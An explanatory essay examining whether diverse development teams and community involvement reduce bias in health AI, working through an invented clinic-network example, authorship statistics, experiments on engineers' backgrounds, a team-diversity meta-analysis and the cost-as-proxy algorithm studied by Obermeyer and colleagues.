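# Diverse Teams and Community Involvement in Developing Health AI

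## How health AI is made and who makes it

Health AI is software that learns from data and that people use for diagnosis, prediction, treatment, the allocation of care or health information. Examples include programs that read X-rays, scores that alert ward staff to a coming infection, and chatbots that answer questions about symptoms. These systems sometimes work worse for some groups of patients than for others, and some address problems that few patients have. Developers therefore often hear that they should build a diverse team and involve the community, meaning the people the system will affect. "Diverse" can refer to demographic differences, such as gender or ethnicity, or to differences in expertise, such as discipline, and people often confuse the two.

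Judging the advice takes some idea of where in development the harm gets in, and of who does the developing now.

### From a problem to a running system

In an invented example, a network of clinics has 1,000 patients with long-term illnesses and enough nurse time to give about 110 of them extra care through regular phone calls and help with medicines. The managers want a model to pick the patients. One patient in ten gets most of their treatment at a free walk-in clinic whose records never reach the network.

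By this point, the managers have already decided that the problem is a shortage of phone calls. If the nurses call on weekday mornings, patients who work those hours won't pick up, and even a perfect list of names wouldn't help them. Somebody has to know how the patients live to notice this.

Next the developers need a target, the outcome that the model learns to predict. No record contains "need for extra care", so they must use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it, such as emergency admissions over the next year or medical bills. A poor choice can do serious harm. Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education*, recall an algorithm guiding care for millions of patients that underestimated the needs of Black patients because its designers had used cost as a proxy for illness. To foresee such a problem,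 developers need to know who goes without care and why.

The next step is choosing the data, and the obvious source is the network's own records. Walk-in patients look healthy in those records because their visits and diagnoses are recorded elsewhere. Real datasets have similar gaps. Gorijavolu, Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Power of Open Health Data* that MIMIC, a free database of intensive-care records, comes from a single academic hospital in Boston with mostly insured, urban patients. Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, mention a skin-condition application for which fewer than 4% of the training images came from people with dark skin. A data scientist who has only the files may never find the gap in the network's records, which a nurse at the walk-in clinic could explain in a minute.

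In training, a program adjusts itself until its predictions fit what happened to past patients. The developers decide which facts about a patient it may use. Even a fact that looks harmless, such as sex, can be ambiguous. *The Extent Of Gender/Sex Variables Included In Clinical Algorithms Across Medical Specialties* (Davis, Danielsen and Hsiao, 2026) examines the tools on MDCalc, an online collection of calculators for clinicians, and reports that such tools typically include sex or gender without stating what it stands for. (Many of these calculators are simple formulas that learn nothing from data, but their developers also choose which facts to include.) The variable might stand for hormones, body size, or doctors' habit of taking some patients' complaints less seriously. In the last case, a model would learn undertreatment as if it were biology. Telling these possibilities apart takes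 knowledge of physiology and of how institutions treat people.

Testing means running the model on patients whose data were not used to train it. The developers decide whose patients to use and whether to report one average or a figure for each group. *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of pneumonia on more than 150,000 American chest X-rays, in which a model did well at the centre that built it and poorly on data from another US institution. It also cites a review of 62 papers on COVID-19 models, half of which neither gave the sociodemographic make-up of the training data nor attempted a test on outside data. A good statistician will know to test each group separately, but someone has to mention that walk-in patients are a group.

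At deployment, the model becomes part of the clinics' daily work. If managers send the invitations through the network's website, patients without an account lose their place on the list, however accurate the model is. Reception staff would probably have predicted this problem.

Monitoring comes last, continues for as long as the system runs, and requires deciding what to count. Nurses can tell whether the patients on the list belong there, but they don't meet the patients the model left off. Giancotti and colleagues open with a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it before independent investigators found that it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. In the invented network, someone would have to look for the missed patients in emergency departments or at the walk-in clinic.

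### Accurate overall, poor for one group

Bias is a systematic error or omission in a system that disadvantages some group of people. Random mistakes that affect everyone equally are not bias, even if there are many of them. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) define bias similarly in *Whose fairness?* and trace it to data, model design, human decisions and wider social structures.

Here is how the network's model might perform. The numbers are invented.

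| | Regular patients | Walk-in patients | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| In need of extra care | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Picked by the model | 108 | 4 | 112 |
| Picked and in need | 81 | 3 | 84 |
| In need but missed | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 96% | 92% | 95.6% |
| Share of those in need whom the model finds | 90% | 30% | 84% |
| Share of those picked who are in need | 75% | 75% | 75% |

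The model is right about 95.6% of the 1,000 patients. It is right about 92% of the 100 walk-in patients, but a model that picked no one for extra care would be right about 90% of them. The model misses seven of the ten walk-in patients who need extra care, and these errors barely lower its overall accuracy because walk-in patients are such a small share of the total.

Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences between groups in how well a system works or in what it gives them. Anyone who uses the word also needs to say which measure they mean. The last two rows of the table show that this model is fair if its picks only have to be equally reliable in both groups (75% in each), but badly unfair if it has to find the same share of the people in need (90% in one group and 30% in the other). Choosing between these measures is a judgement about what the programme is for, not a calculation.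 If its purpose is to reach people in need, the share found seems the more natural measure.

Shrestha and colleagues argue that people treat fairness measures from a few countries as universal. They sorted 692 papers on AI bias by topic and found that the US accounted for 58.3% of first-author output in general fairness research, which supplies definitions and measures to the rest of the field. In health and clinical AI, the US share was 45.2%, followed by Canada at 7.0%. Their count shows that authorship is concentrated, but not whether a wider set of researchers would have settled on different measures.

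Relevance is how far a system addresses a problem that the people affected have, in a form they can use. A model could find every walk-in patient in need and still be irrelevant to them if the calls come while they are at work. The same question applies to research worldwide. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Could AI widen global health inequalities?* (2026) describes a search that found 6,362 papers on AI for eye care, 28.7% of them from China and 19.3% from the US. Research clustered where eye specialists are plentiful, while many countries with a lot of blindness had produced little, though China and India were exceptions. The researchers call this a warning signal. Publication counts do not show where anyone uses the software or whether it helps patients.

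### Who builds it

The most often quoted figures are now dated. They come from Celi and colleagues, who searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, for papers from 2019 and identified 7,314 on clinical AI. Men made up 74.1% of first and last authors. The first author has usually done most of the work, and the last usually leads the group. Data experts such as statisticians made up 59.6% of first authors, and clinicians 36.5%. The US supplied 40.8% of the databases and China 13.7%.

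These numbers are all estimates rather than direct counts of the 7,314 papers. Software guessed each author's gender from the first name, and a machine learning model predicted each author's expertise. The database figure comes from two random samples, totalling 505 papers, that the reviewers labelled by hand. The US share was 48.8% in one sample and 32.7% in the other, a bigger gap than chance would easily produce, so 40.8% is best read as somewhere around 40%.

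Newer counts show the same leading countries in different orders. In *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine*, Klingelhöfer, Braun and colleagues (2025) found 29,192 articles up to 2022, including 9,707 from the US, 7,410 from China and 2,287 from the UK. By 2022, China led in yearly output. A country's output correlated closely with the size of its economy. In ETO's *Research Almanac*, which a centre at Georgetown University maintains, the US accounts for 21% of English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, China and India for 15% each, and the UK for 6%.

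India's place in that list shows that it is too simple to say rich countries dominate. Authors in low- and middle-income countries accounted for 41.8% of authorships on papers citing MIMIC, compared with 4.3% for All of Us, a large US health study, according to Gorijavolu and colleagues. But the World Bank's low- and middle-income category includes both China and India, and researchers who use MIMIC are still studying patients in Boston. *Artificial intelligence for women's reproductive health*, a review of 116 studies, found that just over half were in low- and middle-income countries, but high-income countries had 23 times as many per million women of reproductive age. Among 673 papers that discussed ethical principles for hospital AI, Ihaddouchen and colleagues found that 83% had first authors in high-income countries and none had a first author in a low-income country.

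Women remain a minority of authors in every count, and more so in the senior position.

| Papers | Women among first authors | Women among last authors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical AI, 2019 | 26.4% | 20.5% | Celi and colleagues |
| AI in urology, 2014–2024 | 17.6% | 12.5% | *Gender Authorship Among Urology Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2025) |
| Citing MIMIC | 32.3% | 27.4% | Gorijavolu and colleagues |
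| Citing UK Biobank | 42.2% | 31.3% | Gorijavolu and colleagues |
| Citing OpenSAFELY | 43.0% | 34.6% | Gorijavolu and colleagues |
| Citing All of Us | 42.7% | 37.6% | Gorijavolu and colleagues |

UK Biobank follows about 500,000 volunteers, and OpenSAFELY gives researchers access to English primary care records. Many papers that cite these two, or All of Us, have nothing to do with AI. Only MIMIC is used mainly by computer science researchers, who account for 43.3% of its papers, and it has the lowest share of women of the four. For comparison, *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review* reports that women are 39.2% of first authors across PubMed. That figure includes papers dating back to 1781, so the current share in biomedicine is probably higher. All these studies infer gender from names. This method fails more often for East African, Arabic,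 and South and Southeast Asian names, and it cannot identify people who are neither men nor women.

Clinicians may still have worked on the papers counted in the 59.6% figure, since a statistician who is first author may have doctors as co-authors. In *A scoping review of self-supervised representation learning for clinical decision making*, Zheng, Bensahla and colleagues (2025) looked at whole teams in 46 studies of models that learn from health records, and found medical experts working with data scientists in 33 of them (72%). These studies cover a small and rather technical part of the field, but whole teams are a better guide to who took part than first authors alone.

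Giancotti and colleagues examined what 36 health AI programmes at US universities advertise and identified 92 instructors. Of these, 76.1% came from computational disciplines, 16.3% from medicine, and only three people (3.3%) from the social sciences and humanities. Of the 51 whose gender the researchers could determine, 66.7% were men. Half the programmes had students work in teams, but only five deliberately put clinical and technical people together or gave the teams clinical mentors. Advertised curricula may differ from what is taught, and the study covered instructors rather than developers, but these instructors train future developers.

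Authorship counts have two gaps. They mostly record gender and country, and seldom disability, class, or lived experience, which is the knowledge someone gains by having a condition, using a service or belonging to an affected group. They also largely miss the teams that build commercial systems, because the people who write papers are not the same people who make products. *From assistant to collaborator* found that 4.3% of the institutions behind 100 studies of AI for kidney failure were from industry. In ETO's data, Siemens published more articles than any other company, with 267 in six years, compared with 2,397 from Harvard.

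### The safeguard claim and its three parts

Diverse teams and community involvement are recommended as safeguards against bias and irrelevance. This advice combines three claims: that developers' backgrounds matter, that their expertise matters, and that patients and communities should have a say. In the invented network, a developer who grew up using the free clinic might notice the gap in the records. A sociologist who studies how uninsured people find care might notice it too, regardless of background. The clinic's patients could also point it out, provided that the managers asked them before finalizing the target and were willing to change it. One person can fit all three descriptions, which is partly why the claims get grouped together.

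To support the claim that a team's demographic make-up itself leads to fairer or more relevant systems, researchers would need to compare teams with the same skills, data and time but different demographics. They would then need to measure the systems those teams built, for instance by the share of people in need whom each system finds in each group. Holding skills constant is very important because computer science has fewer women than medicine does, so a raw comparison of mixed and mostly male teams could easily pick up a difference between disciplines. Counting authors can't provide this evidence, and Celi and colleagues leave open what the gender imbalance they found means for patients.

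The argument for including varied expertise is that people with particular knowledge catch particular errors. The 16 people who wrote *Introducing the Team Card*, a paper on the governance of medical AI, put this idea into practice. Most were clinicians, engineers or data scientists, and the others included anthropologists and bioethicists. Showing that such a mix helps would take more than a list of professions. Researchers could compare results on the same task with and without the clinician or social scientist, or they could document a decision that changed because of what someone knew and show through a test that the change helped.

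Community involvement means taking part in decisions about a system, which is different from supplying data or answering a survey. Evidence of its effects would be a record of what people asked for, which decisions changed as a result, and how the system then worked for them. Such records are scarce because developers rarely involve communities. Some supporters would add that people who must live with a system's decisions should have a say even if the model doesn't improve. Measuring accuracy can't confirm or refute that claim, because it is about rights.

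## Choosing the mix of people on a development team

Suppose the managers of the invented clinic network can afford a development team of five. Five people can't cover every combination of gender, ethnicity, class, discipline and experience of the free clinic, so the managers need to decide which differences matter for this model and what would count as a good mix.

### What to count

A team can be very mixed in one attribute and completely uniform in another. For example, five women from five countries who all trained as statisticians differ completely in nationality but not at all in gender or discipline.

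Settling on an attribute still leaves open what "diverse" means. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish three concepts, which they take from the philosophy of science:

- On an egalitarian concept, a team is most diverse when every group has an equal share of the places.
- On a representative concept, it is most diverse when its shares match those of a chosen population.
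- On a normic concept, it is more diverse the further it departs from the group that dominates society, or the more weight it gives to people whom society has marginalised.

The paper's example is a population with four ethnic groups. Group A makes up 40% of the population and has long dominated positions of power. Groups B, C and D each make up 20%, and D has historically been excluded from important decisions. The table compares three teams from the paper with a fourth that mirrors the population.

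| Team | Shares of A, B, C, D | Blau's index | Distance from the population | Share from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-heavy | 60%, 20%, 20%, 0% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0% |
| D-heavy | 0%, 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Even | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 25% |
| Mirror | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.72 | 0 | 20% |

Blau's index is a common egalitarian measure. It is one minus the sum of the squared shares, so for the A-heavy team it is 1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0²) = 0.56. This is the chance that two random draws from the team come from different groups, if the same person can be drawn twice. The D-heavy team also scores 0.56 because it has the same shares in a different order.

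A team's distance from the population is half the sum of the absolute differences between the team's shares and the population's. This is (0.2 + 0 + 0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2 for the A-heavy team and (0.4 + 0 + 0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4 for the D-heavy team. If each team has five people, the managers would have to replace one person on the A-heavy team or two on the D-heavy team to match the population.

The even team scores highest on the egalitarian measure, the mirror team on the representative one and the D-heavy team on the normic one. The right measure depends on why the managers want a mix. An egalitarian measure suits managers who want a wide range of experience on the team. A representative one fits better if the team will make decisions on the patients' behalf, but then someone has to choose which population the team should represent, because a team can closely mirror the country's computing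 graduates and look nothing like the clinics' patients.

A normic measure seems the natural choice if the concern is that health care already serves some people badly. Walk-in patients are one in ten of the network's patients, so their proportional share of a team of five would be half a place, whereas a normic team might include one or two of them.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga give two cautions about normic concepts. The first concerns the argument, made by some philosophers, that marginalised people can understand institutions better than those who benefit from them. This understanding takes active engagement with the issues and does not come automatically from belonging to a group, and research is needed to find out whether it gives an advantage on a particular task. The second caution is about tokenism, which means including people for appearance without giving them any chance to change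 a decision. Because a normic concept allows a single person to be called "diverse", managers could misuse it by hiring one such person and considering the job done.

Blau's index also has two quirks that matter when setting a target. In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) pooled hundreds of studies and found that more than a third of the results relied on the index. They point out that in a team of men and women, going from no women to 10% raises the index by 0.18, while going from 40% to 50% raises it by only 0.02. The index also treats every category as equally different from every other, so a cardiologist and a heart surgeon add as much variety as a cardiologist and a programmer.

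### How a mix might help

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe two mechanisms by which a demographic mix could make a team better at its work.

One benefit of a diverse team is a wider range of knowledge. On a hard task, nobody knows everything that matters. People with similar lives and training tend to know and miss the same things, so adding more of them helps little, whereas people with different lives may fill each other's gaps. This works only if the task is complicated enough to need several people's knowledge and open enough for them to use it, and if their different backgrounds give them different relevant knowledge. For example, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite research showing that women, Black and Latino doctors are more likely to serve communities that health care has neglected, so they have seen more of those patients. It is much harder to see how a developer's ethnicity would help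 in choosing a model's technical settings.

Computer simulations give the idea some support. In some of them, a varied group outperforms a group whose members are individually more capable. But these simulations often assume that people think differently and don't examine whether demographic differences are the cause.

Diversity can also help by making people share and check information more carefully, even if everyone on the team knows the same things. People in a uniform group tend to assume that their colleagues already know what they know, so they leave things out. They hesitate to disagree, and they accept each other's claims too quickly. In the clinic network, for example, five data scientists from the same course might each notice that the records contain no visits to the free clinic, and each assume that someone else has dealt with it. In a visibly mixed group, people expect others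 to see things differently, so they explain and check more.

This second effect depends on people talking to each other and knowing, or thinking they know, something about each other's backgrounds. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga list openness to difference, fairly equal power and support from leaders among the conditions that help. They warn that without these conditions, adding a few people from underrepresented groups and waiting for results may set those people up to fail. They cite an analysis of three decades of US doctoral dissertations, which found that students from underrepresented groups were more likely to produce innovative work but got less credit for it when they looked for academic jobs.

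In experiments that Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite, mixed groups solved problems better than uniform groups but felt more uneasy and less certain. Mixed groups may also take longer to agree. A manager who judges a team by how smoothly its meetings go could easily prefer the worse team. Over months, though, the unease can harm the team, for instance if dominant members start to push others out.

Mixing disciplines can broaden a team's knowledge more directly than mixing demographic groups, though people from different fields often misunderstand each other.

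### Four hundred engineers and one task

The most direct experiment on whether developers' backgrounds affect bias comes from outside health. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers each to write a program that predicts people's maths scores from biographical details on a job application. About four fifths of the engineers were on a university bootcamp and did the task as graded homework. The rest were more experienced freelancers. The data came from an international survey in which adults had taken a maths test, so the researchers knew people's actual scores.

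They assigned the engineers at random to four groups.

| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Representative | None |
| Skewed | None |
| Skewed | A reminder that the data might be biased |
| Skewed | The reminder and a short plain guide to correcting for a skewed sample |

In the trial's registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the skewed data as a "dataset of convenience" with realistic selection bias against women. Each engineer's program then made predictions for 20,000 new people, and the researchers compared all 8.2 million predictions with the true scores. They also gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, to see whether the prediction changed.

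Biased data was the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from its effect on the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code than others. Engineers who did well on a psychological test of implicit bias about gender and careers showed no advantage either. But these comparisons are weaker than the comparison of datasets, because nobody can assign gender or ethnicity at random. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, which is around 20 people, or five in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Women made up 29%, so the result for gender deserves more weight.

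The extra help had mixed effects. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their scatter, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most didn't understand it, and their programs did worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. Knowing how to correct a skewed sample seems to have helped, which slightly favours expertise, but the engineers who understood the guide may have been better at the task anyway.

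Cowgill and colleagues did find that engineers in the same demographic group, particularly men, tended to make similar errors. Men were more likely to be wrong about the same people as other men, but they were not more biased individually. The finding is easy to misread, and VentureBeat had to correct the headline and text of its report on the experiment. The original headline seems to have called white men the worst at reducing AI bias.

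### What averaging can fix

Cowgill and colleagues suggest using this pattern by averaging the predictions of a man and a woman. The gain follows from a short calculation.

Suppose that each engineer's prediction has a random error with variance σ², and that the two engineers' errors have correlation ρ. A correlation of 1 means that their errors always move together, and 0 means that knowing one error tells you nothing about the other. The variance of the averaged error is

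(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2.

If ρ is 1, averaging gains nothing. If ρ is 0, it halves the variance.

Averaging does not remove a bias that both engineers share. If both programs put women's scores five points too low, the average is also five points too low. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for women's scores. The last column is the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias.

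| Prediction | Variance | Bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 100 | −5 | 125 |
| Average of two, ρ = 0.8 | 90 | −5 | 115 |
| Average of two, ρ = 0 | 50 | −5 | 75 |

Adding more engineers who are similar to each other doesn't help much. With ρ at 0.8, the average of ten still has a variance of 82, and adding more can't bring it below 80.

So averaging male and female engineers' predictions makes them more accurate but still underestimates women's scores by just as much on average. It would reduce that bias only if the engineers' biases differed. The male and female engineers both worked with skewed data, and Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that their biases differed by gender.

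The calculation also applies only when people build separate models and then combine them, not when a team discusses its way to a single model. The benefit comes from the models having different errors, so one person might also get it by writing two programs that use sufficiently different methods.

### The parts the experiment left out

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga object that this experiment can't show whether mixed teams help. The engineers worked alone, so there was no discussion that a mix of people could improve. The researchers running the experiment had already chosen what to predict and how to score it, and they had disguised the names of the variables. An engineer who knew a lot about why some adults leave school early, for example, would have struggled to use that knowledge.

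The objection is sound, but it isn't evidence that mixed teams help. It is also awkward for employers because, as Fazelpour and De-Arteaga accept, many engineers do work this way. If the clinics' managers choose the target and the data themselves and then hire a varied team to fit the model, the result of Cowgill and colleagues is probably the best guide to what they will get. A mixed team is more likely to help if its members join before those choices are made.

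A more recent experiment did let people talk and make choices. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, put 54 software students into 27 random pairs. Each pair rated 24 proposed features for a bank's loan-approval AI from 1 (don't build it) to 4 (high priority). Eight features promoted fairness, eight threatened it and eight were unrelated to it. One of the threatening features would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. The researchers then compared 13 pairs that included at least one LGBTQ person with 14 pairs in which both students were heterosexual.

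| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features given top priority (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Unfair features rejected (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fairness score (the two added together, of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |

The title is stronger than these numbers justify. The overall gap is less than half a decision out of 16, and the researchers ran no significance tests because the sample was small. The diverse pairs rejected more unfair features but gave top priority to fewer fair ones. Magalhães and colleagues also report that the diverse pairs made slightly fewer outright mistakes, meaning fair features rejected or unfair ones given top priority (2.15 against 2.29). But subtracting their other published figures from the eight features of each type gives about 2.2 mistakes for both groups.

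The design also has problems. The researchers decided to compare pairs by sexual orientation after collecting the questionnaires, partly because it split the pairs into groups of similar size. A pair of two LGBTQ students would also have counted as diverse, so even a large gap could have come from the students' individual views rather than from the mix. The study does offer a workable method, which someone could repeat with several hundred professional developers and a health system in place of the bank.

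### Hundreds of studies of ordinary teams

There is much more research on whether mixed teams perform better in general. Wallrich and colleagues combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, many of them from China and other non-English-speaking countries. They looked at correlations between diversity and performance, which run from −1 to 1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that goes with variation in diversity.

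| Differences among team members | Average correlation with performance | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic (mostly gender and age) | 0.014 | 0.02% |
| Cognitive (mostly level and subject of education) | 0.020 | 0.04% |
| Job-related (mostly role and time in the job) | 0.042 | 0.18% |
| All | 0.024 | 0.06% |

Before starting, the researchers decided to treat any correlation below 0.1, which would explain 1% of the variation, as too small to matter. All of these averages are well below that. If performance and diversity both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.024 means that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams does better about 51% of the time.

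Wallrich and colleagues estimate that about four in five of the underlying correlations lie between −0.17 and 0.22, so diversity goes with noticeably better performance in some settings and noticeably worse in others. Differences in education and role were linked a little more strongly to performance when the task was complex. The correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams, against 0.020 for other teams, and it was similarly higher for creative work. It was also higher in countries where people are less accepting of unequal power. These results fit the idea that a mixed team helps when people need varied knowledge and can speak up. But even 0.058 is tiny, and the correlation for demographic diversity did not clearly differ when tasks were complex or creative.

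Developing a health AI model is complex research work, so the higher figures are probably the relevant ones. But nearly half of the results concerned management teams, and performance could mean profit, productivity or a boss's rating, none of which measures whether a product works equally well for different groups. A team's mix of people might not make it more productive but could still help it notice a missing group of patients.

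The data are limited on some of the points that matter most here. Only 9% of the demographic results concerned race or ethnicity. Wallrich and colleagues could not test the conditions that Fazelpour and De-Arteaga consider essential, because too few studies recorded whether team members felt safe to speak or whether the organisation welcomed differences. Studies that found a harmful effect of demographic diversity also appear to have been less likely to be published, so the true average may be lower than 0.014.

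These findings count against any general promise that a demographic mix will improve a team's results. They say much less about fairness.

### Who chooses what to invent

A team's demographics may be more likely to affect the relevance of its work, because inventors often choose which problem to work on. In *Who do we invent for?*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) found that US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 by all-female teams were 35% more likely than those by all-male teams to focus on women's health. The pattern held across decades and research areas, so it isn't simply a result of more women working in fields such as gynaecology. For teams made up mostly of women, the figure was 18%, according to *Fewer women receiving biomedical patents means fewer inventions to treat women* (2021).

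Koning explained in The Conversation that the team classified 441,504 patents as female-focused, male-focused or neutral, using a US National Library of Medicine program that analyzed each patent's title, abstract and opening text. *Patently harmful*, from McGill University, where Ferguson worked, adds that female inventors were more likely to test whether an invention affects men and women differently. Such testing would also be useful in health AI.

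The 35% is a relative figure. If, hypothetically, 10 in every 100 patents by all-male teams focused on women's health, 13 or 14 in every 100 by all-female teams would. The data are also observational, and women who already cared about women's health may have been more likely to become inventors or to work together. The researchers estimate that about 6,500 female-focused inventions are missing because so few women got to patent. This assumes that the women who never became inventors would have made choices like those of the women who did. Patents also show only what inventors worked on, so these figures don't measure whether the inventions helped patients.

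This study suggests that it matters who gets to choose the problem, and that a field with more women in charge would work on different problems. It isn't evidence for mixed teams, because an all-female team has a Blau's index of zero for gender, just like an all-male team. An earlier version of the research, *Female Inventors and Inventions* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2019), supports this interpretation, as it found a stronger effect when the lead inventor was a woman. For the clinic network, this suggests that hiring someone who knows the free clinic will achieve little if the managers have already decided what to build.

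### What developers believe

Some developers are convinced that mixed teams catch more bias. In June and July 2024, researchers interviewed 25 people who worked on four AI projects at one company with offices in Brazil and Portugal. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) lists six benefits that these developers described, including earlier detection of bias, more empathy with users and fairer decisions.

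The most concrete example came from a project to translate sign language. Several developers talked about a deaf colleague, and one said that having a deaf person on the project "completely changed the way we worked". Another said the colleague's presence made the team reconsider how people would interact with the system. This is plausibly a case of lived experience changing a design, but it is also a case of expertise, since a deaf colleague may well know sign language and the habits of its users far better than the rest of the team. The story is therefore weak evidence for demographic diversity in general.

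The interviews record what the developers believe, but nobody measured the bias of the four systems or compared them with systems built by more uniform teams. The developers knew that the interviewers wanted to hear about diversity and bias, and that the researchers could tell who had given each answer. None of them reported any conflict or difficulty, which is odd because other studies often find some. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that people may have given the answers that seemed most acceptable. Twenty of the 25 developers were white and one was Black, so they had little first-hand experience of racially mixed teams.

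Another 2026 paper, *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola), lists six warning signs that bias may be building up in a project, and one of them is a team of similar people. The paper appears to draw on the same interviews, since the dates, the four projects and the make-up of the 25 interviewees all match, so it is probably not independent confirmation. It also draws on observations of online discussions and on project documents, but its support for this warning sign consists of interviewees' opinions.

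### Filling the five places

This research gives the clinics' managers some reason to start by identifying what knowledge the project lacks, though it doesn't establish which five people they should hire. They might list what nobody involved so far can explain, such as where walk-in patients' records go or why people miss phone calls, and look for someone who can. That could lead them to choose a nurse from the free clinic, a social scientist, and a data scientist who has corrected skewed samples.

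Teams would also benefit from involving these people before setting the model's target, and from giving them enough authority to change it. A nurse who joins as an adviser once the model is running has the relevant knowledge but little opportunity to use it.

### Inclusion as a matter of justice

So far, this section has treated a mixed team as a means to a better system. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga think this justification is not enough. They criticise the "business case" for diversity, the idea that institutions should value diversity only to the extent that it improves performance. In their view, this treats a uniform team as normal and makes people from marginalised groups prove their usefulness before they can join, when nobody asks the majority to do the same.

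If inclusion is a matter of justice, people are owed a fair chance at influential and well-paid work, and a correlation of 0.014 doesn't change that. Wallrich and colleagues agree that the moral and legal case for equal opportunity does not depend on their results. They also worry that promising better performance could backfire, because people may decide the effort was a mistake when performance doesn't improve. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga add that the practical benefits are most likely where people already value diversity for other reasons, because newcomers there have a better chance of being heard.

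People who accept this argument can still disagree about what a fair team looks like. Those who value equal participation would choose the even team in the earlier table, those who value democratic representation would choose the mirror team, and those who want to make up for past exclusion would choose the D-heavy team. Others would say that fair hiring is enough, whatever mix it produces.

The argument also concerns the people who build the system. Sharing an ethnicity with one of the developers does not give a patient at the free clinic any say over the model. A fairly recruited team can still build a model that misses seven in ten of the walk-in patients who need help.

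## Choosing the problem, the outcome to predict and the groups to compare

Once the clinic network has a team, it has to decide what problem to solve, what outcome the model should predict, and which groups' results to compare. Good programming can't make up for a mistake in any of these decisions.

Developers can choose the wrong problem even if their software predicts accurately. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *How to Understand and Fix Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Health Tools* (2022), the health policy researcher Christina Silcox gives the example of software that predicts which patients will miss appointments. Many US clinics double-book those patients' slots to avoid losing revenue. Black, Latino and Native American patients more often lack transport, paid sick leave or affordable insurance, so they are more likely to miss appointments. When both patients booked for a slot turn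 up, one has to wait or both get a rushed visit.

Silcox would rather predict what would help each patient attend, such as transport, a reminder call or a video consultation. That model is harder to build because a clinic's records show who missed an appointment, but probably not who would have come if offered a lift. Developers often choose the easier question because they already have the data for it.

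The choice of disease can also affect which groups benefit most from a tool. Abràmoff, Tarver and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for addressing bias in artificial intelligence for health equity*, give the example of glaucoma, one form of which is more common in Asian populations and another in Black and Latino populations.

### Equal cost, unequal need

The best-known case of a badly chosen target is a commercial algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness. Large US health systems used it to pick patients for programmes like the one in the invented network. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, as well as the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors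 to consider others above the 55th percentile.

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs over the next year.

An example with invented numbers shows how this target produced the gap. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year for a White patient, but only $1,600 for a Black patient, who finds care harder to get. A model that predicts cost perfectly will give the same $8,000 score to a White patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five. If patients need a score of at least $8,000 to get extra help, a White patient with four illnesses will get it, but an equally ill Black patient, who scores $6,400, will not.

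In the real data, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Their costs were lower for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other explanations, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

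A developer who checked the scores against costs would have found little wrong. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The disparity appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with illness.

They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

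| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top-ranked group. That group then accounted for a smaller share of spending and a larger share of illness, which suits a programme meant to help sick people better than one meant to save money.

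When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

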